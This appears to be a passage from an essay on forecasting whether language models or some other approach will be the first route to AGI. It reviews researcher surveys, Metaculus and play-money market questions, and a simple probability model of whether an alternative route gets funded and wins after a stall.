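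We can partly check the results of a 2012 and 2013 survey in which Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked about 170 researchers which approaches might contribute most to human-level AI. Respondents could choose several. About 48% chose cognitive science, the most popular answer, while about 40% chose neural networks, 37% faster hardware, 36% large datasets, and 29% each whole brain emulation and evolutionary methods. The combination of neural networks, hardware and data has since produced much more progress than anything else on the list, so the respondents underrated it, though not unreasonably.

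The share of respondents who chose emulation depended almost entirely on which group Müller and Bostrom asked. None of the highly cited AI researchers chose it, but 46% of the people from AGI conferences did. Surveys of today's neolab founders and of OpenAI staff would probably differ just as much.

A panel can discuss ideas that a questionnaire leaves out, but it is a worse guide to how many people share them. In March 2025, a task force of the Computing Community Consortium (CCC), an American research body, held roundtables with AI researchers about what might come next. The CCC's *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025) gives the views of its authors, not of the researchers they consulted.

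### Questions on forecasting platforms

Barnett asked users of Metaculus, a forecasting platform where anyone can give a probability and change it later, *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?* In about October 2024, the median forecast from 267 forecasters was 95%.

The mean was 84.8%, which suggests that a minority strongly disagreed. If the majority all said 95% and the minority all said 10%, the minority would be 12% of the total.

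The forecast does little to distinguish between present-day routes, because nearly all of them use deep learning. LeCun's world models, Silver's reinforcement learners and the robots of Physical Intelligence would all count as a yes. A brain emulation presumably would not, so the median leaves at most 5% for emulation, hand-written programs and everything else combined. The forecast is also compatible with the AAAI result, since someone could expect AGI to come from a deep-learning method not yet invented. Metaculus also had a question about transformers, at 32%, but it was about whether transformer-derived designs would accelerate progress, not whether the first AGI would be one.

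Two play-money markets address language models more directly. In *Will the first artificial superintelligence (ASI) be a large language model (LLM)?*, the price in December 2025 implied a 39% chance. Few people had traded, and the creator planned to judge by instinct whether a system was superintelligent and to hold a poll on whether it was an LLM. A commenter objected that people would build an AGI and the AGI would build the superintelligence, with a design nobody could guess. If so, the first AGI could be a language model and the market could still resolve to "no".

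In the market *Are LLMs capable of reaching AGI?*, one trader bet against the claim when it was priced at 70%. Another complained that the market could almost never resolve to "no", because failure so far doesn't prove that success is impossible. A third doubted that OpenAI's current agents were "unambigously an LLM", and compared the language model to a car's engine, which is useless without a gearbox.

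A better question would be whether the first AGI began its training by predicting human-written text. Its makers could answer that from their records. Emu3 would count as a yes, and a system built on Silver's principles would count as a no. Language models would still get the credit for an AGI that gained most of its abilities in later training, but everyone would know in advance how the judge would rule.

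Even a well-worded question gives traders little reason to be careful if it may take decades to resolve. Someone who buys at 39% has to leave their play money in the market until a superintelligence exists, and by then they may care much less about it.

### Why a route can be tried and still not come first

Seven routes could each have a 90% chance of a serious attempt, because several can be tried at once. But their chances of reaching general AI first can't add up to more than 100%, so a forecaster who gives language models an 80% chance of doing so has 20% left to divide among all the others, however many companies are working on them.

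Splitting the forecast into steps makes the difference clearer. Take a route that has no large backer yet, and let

- s be the chance that language models stall before AGI,
- a the chance that, after a stall, somebody spends at least $1 billion a year on the route,
- f the chance that the route then reaches AGI before every rival, including repaired language models.

The chance that the route is adopted after a stall and comes first is

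s × a × f

If s is 30%, a is 80% and f is 20%, the result is 4.8%. These values are only illustrative.

Someone might also fund the route as a hedge without any stall. If the chance of that is h, then

chance that somebody tries it = s × a + (1 − s) × h

With h at 50%, this is 24% + 35%, or 59%. A route can therefore be more likely than not to get a billion dollars a year and still have less than a 5% chance of winning after a stall. The hedge might also overtake language models that were still improving, but a 2% chance of that would add only 0.7 percentage points to its chance of winning.

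The next table changes one value at a time:

| Change | Somebody tries it | It comes first after a stall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 4.8% |
| Chance of a stall 10% | 53% | 1.6% |
| Chance of a stall 60% | 68% | 9.6% |
| Chance of adoption 40% | 47% | 2.4% |
| Chance of adoption 100% | 65% | 6.0% |
| Chance of beating rivals 5% | 59% | 1.2% |
| Chance of beating rivals 50% | 59% | 12.0% |

The chance that the route is attempted stays near one half throughout, while its chance of coming first varies tenfold. If adoption by a large company were certain, the chance of coming first would rise only from 4.8% to 6%, so news that a large company has adopted a route should only slightly change a forecast of the winner. Evidence that the route works, or that language models are stalling, should change the forecast more. Even with all three values at their highest, the route comes first only 30%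 of the time.

The steps also depend on each other. Suppose that half of possible stalls come from a weakness of text, which the new route avoids, and half from a weakness shared by every kind of neural network. In the first case, the chance of adoption might be 100% and the chance of beating rivals 35%. In the second, those chances might be 60% and 5%. The averages are still 80% and 20%, but the chance of coming first rises to 5.7%, because adoption is most likely when the route is most useful. That chance would fall if investors tended to adopt whatever resembled the method that had just failed.

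The figures are smaller still for a single country. The earlier guesses put the chance of paying for a costly alternative after a stall at 12% for China and 6% for the United States. With s at 30% and f at 20%, China's programme would come first about 0.7% of the time and America's about 0.4%. Those guesses were for spending of $5 billion a year for a decade, so they exclude cheaper attempts, which are more likely.

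Conditional forecasts are hard to learn from, because a forecast of what happens after a stall can't be scored if no stall occurs. With s at 30%, 70% of them can't be scored. Scott Alexander's estimate, based on the time since the last big advance, has a related limit, since it gives a chance that some new method will arrive without identifying the method. It would help if forecasters published s, a and f separately. If a stall did come, anyone could then check within a few years whether the money had followed, without waiting for AGI.
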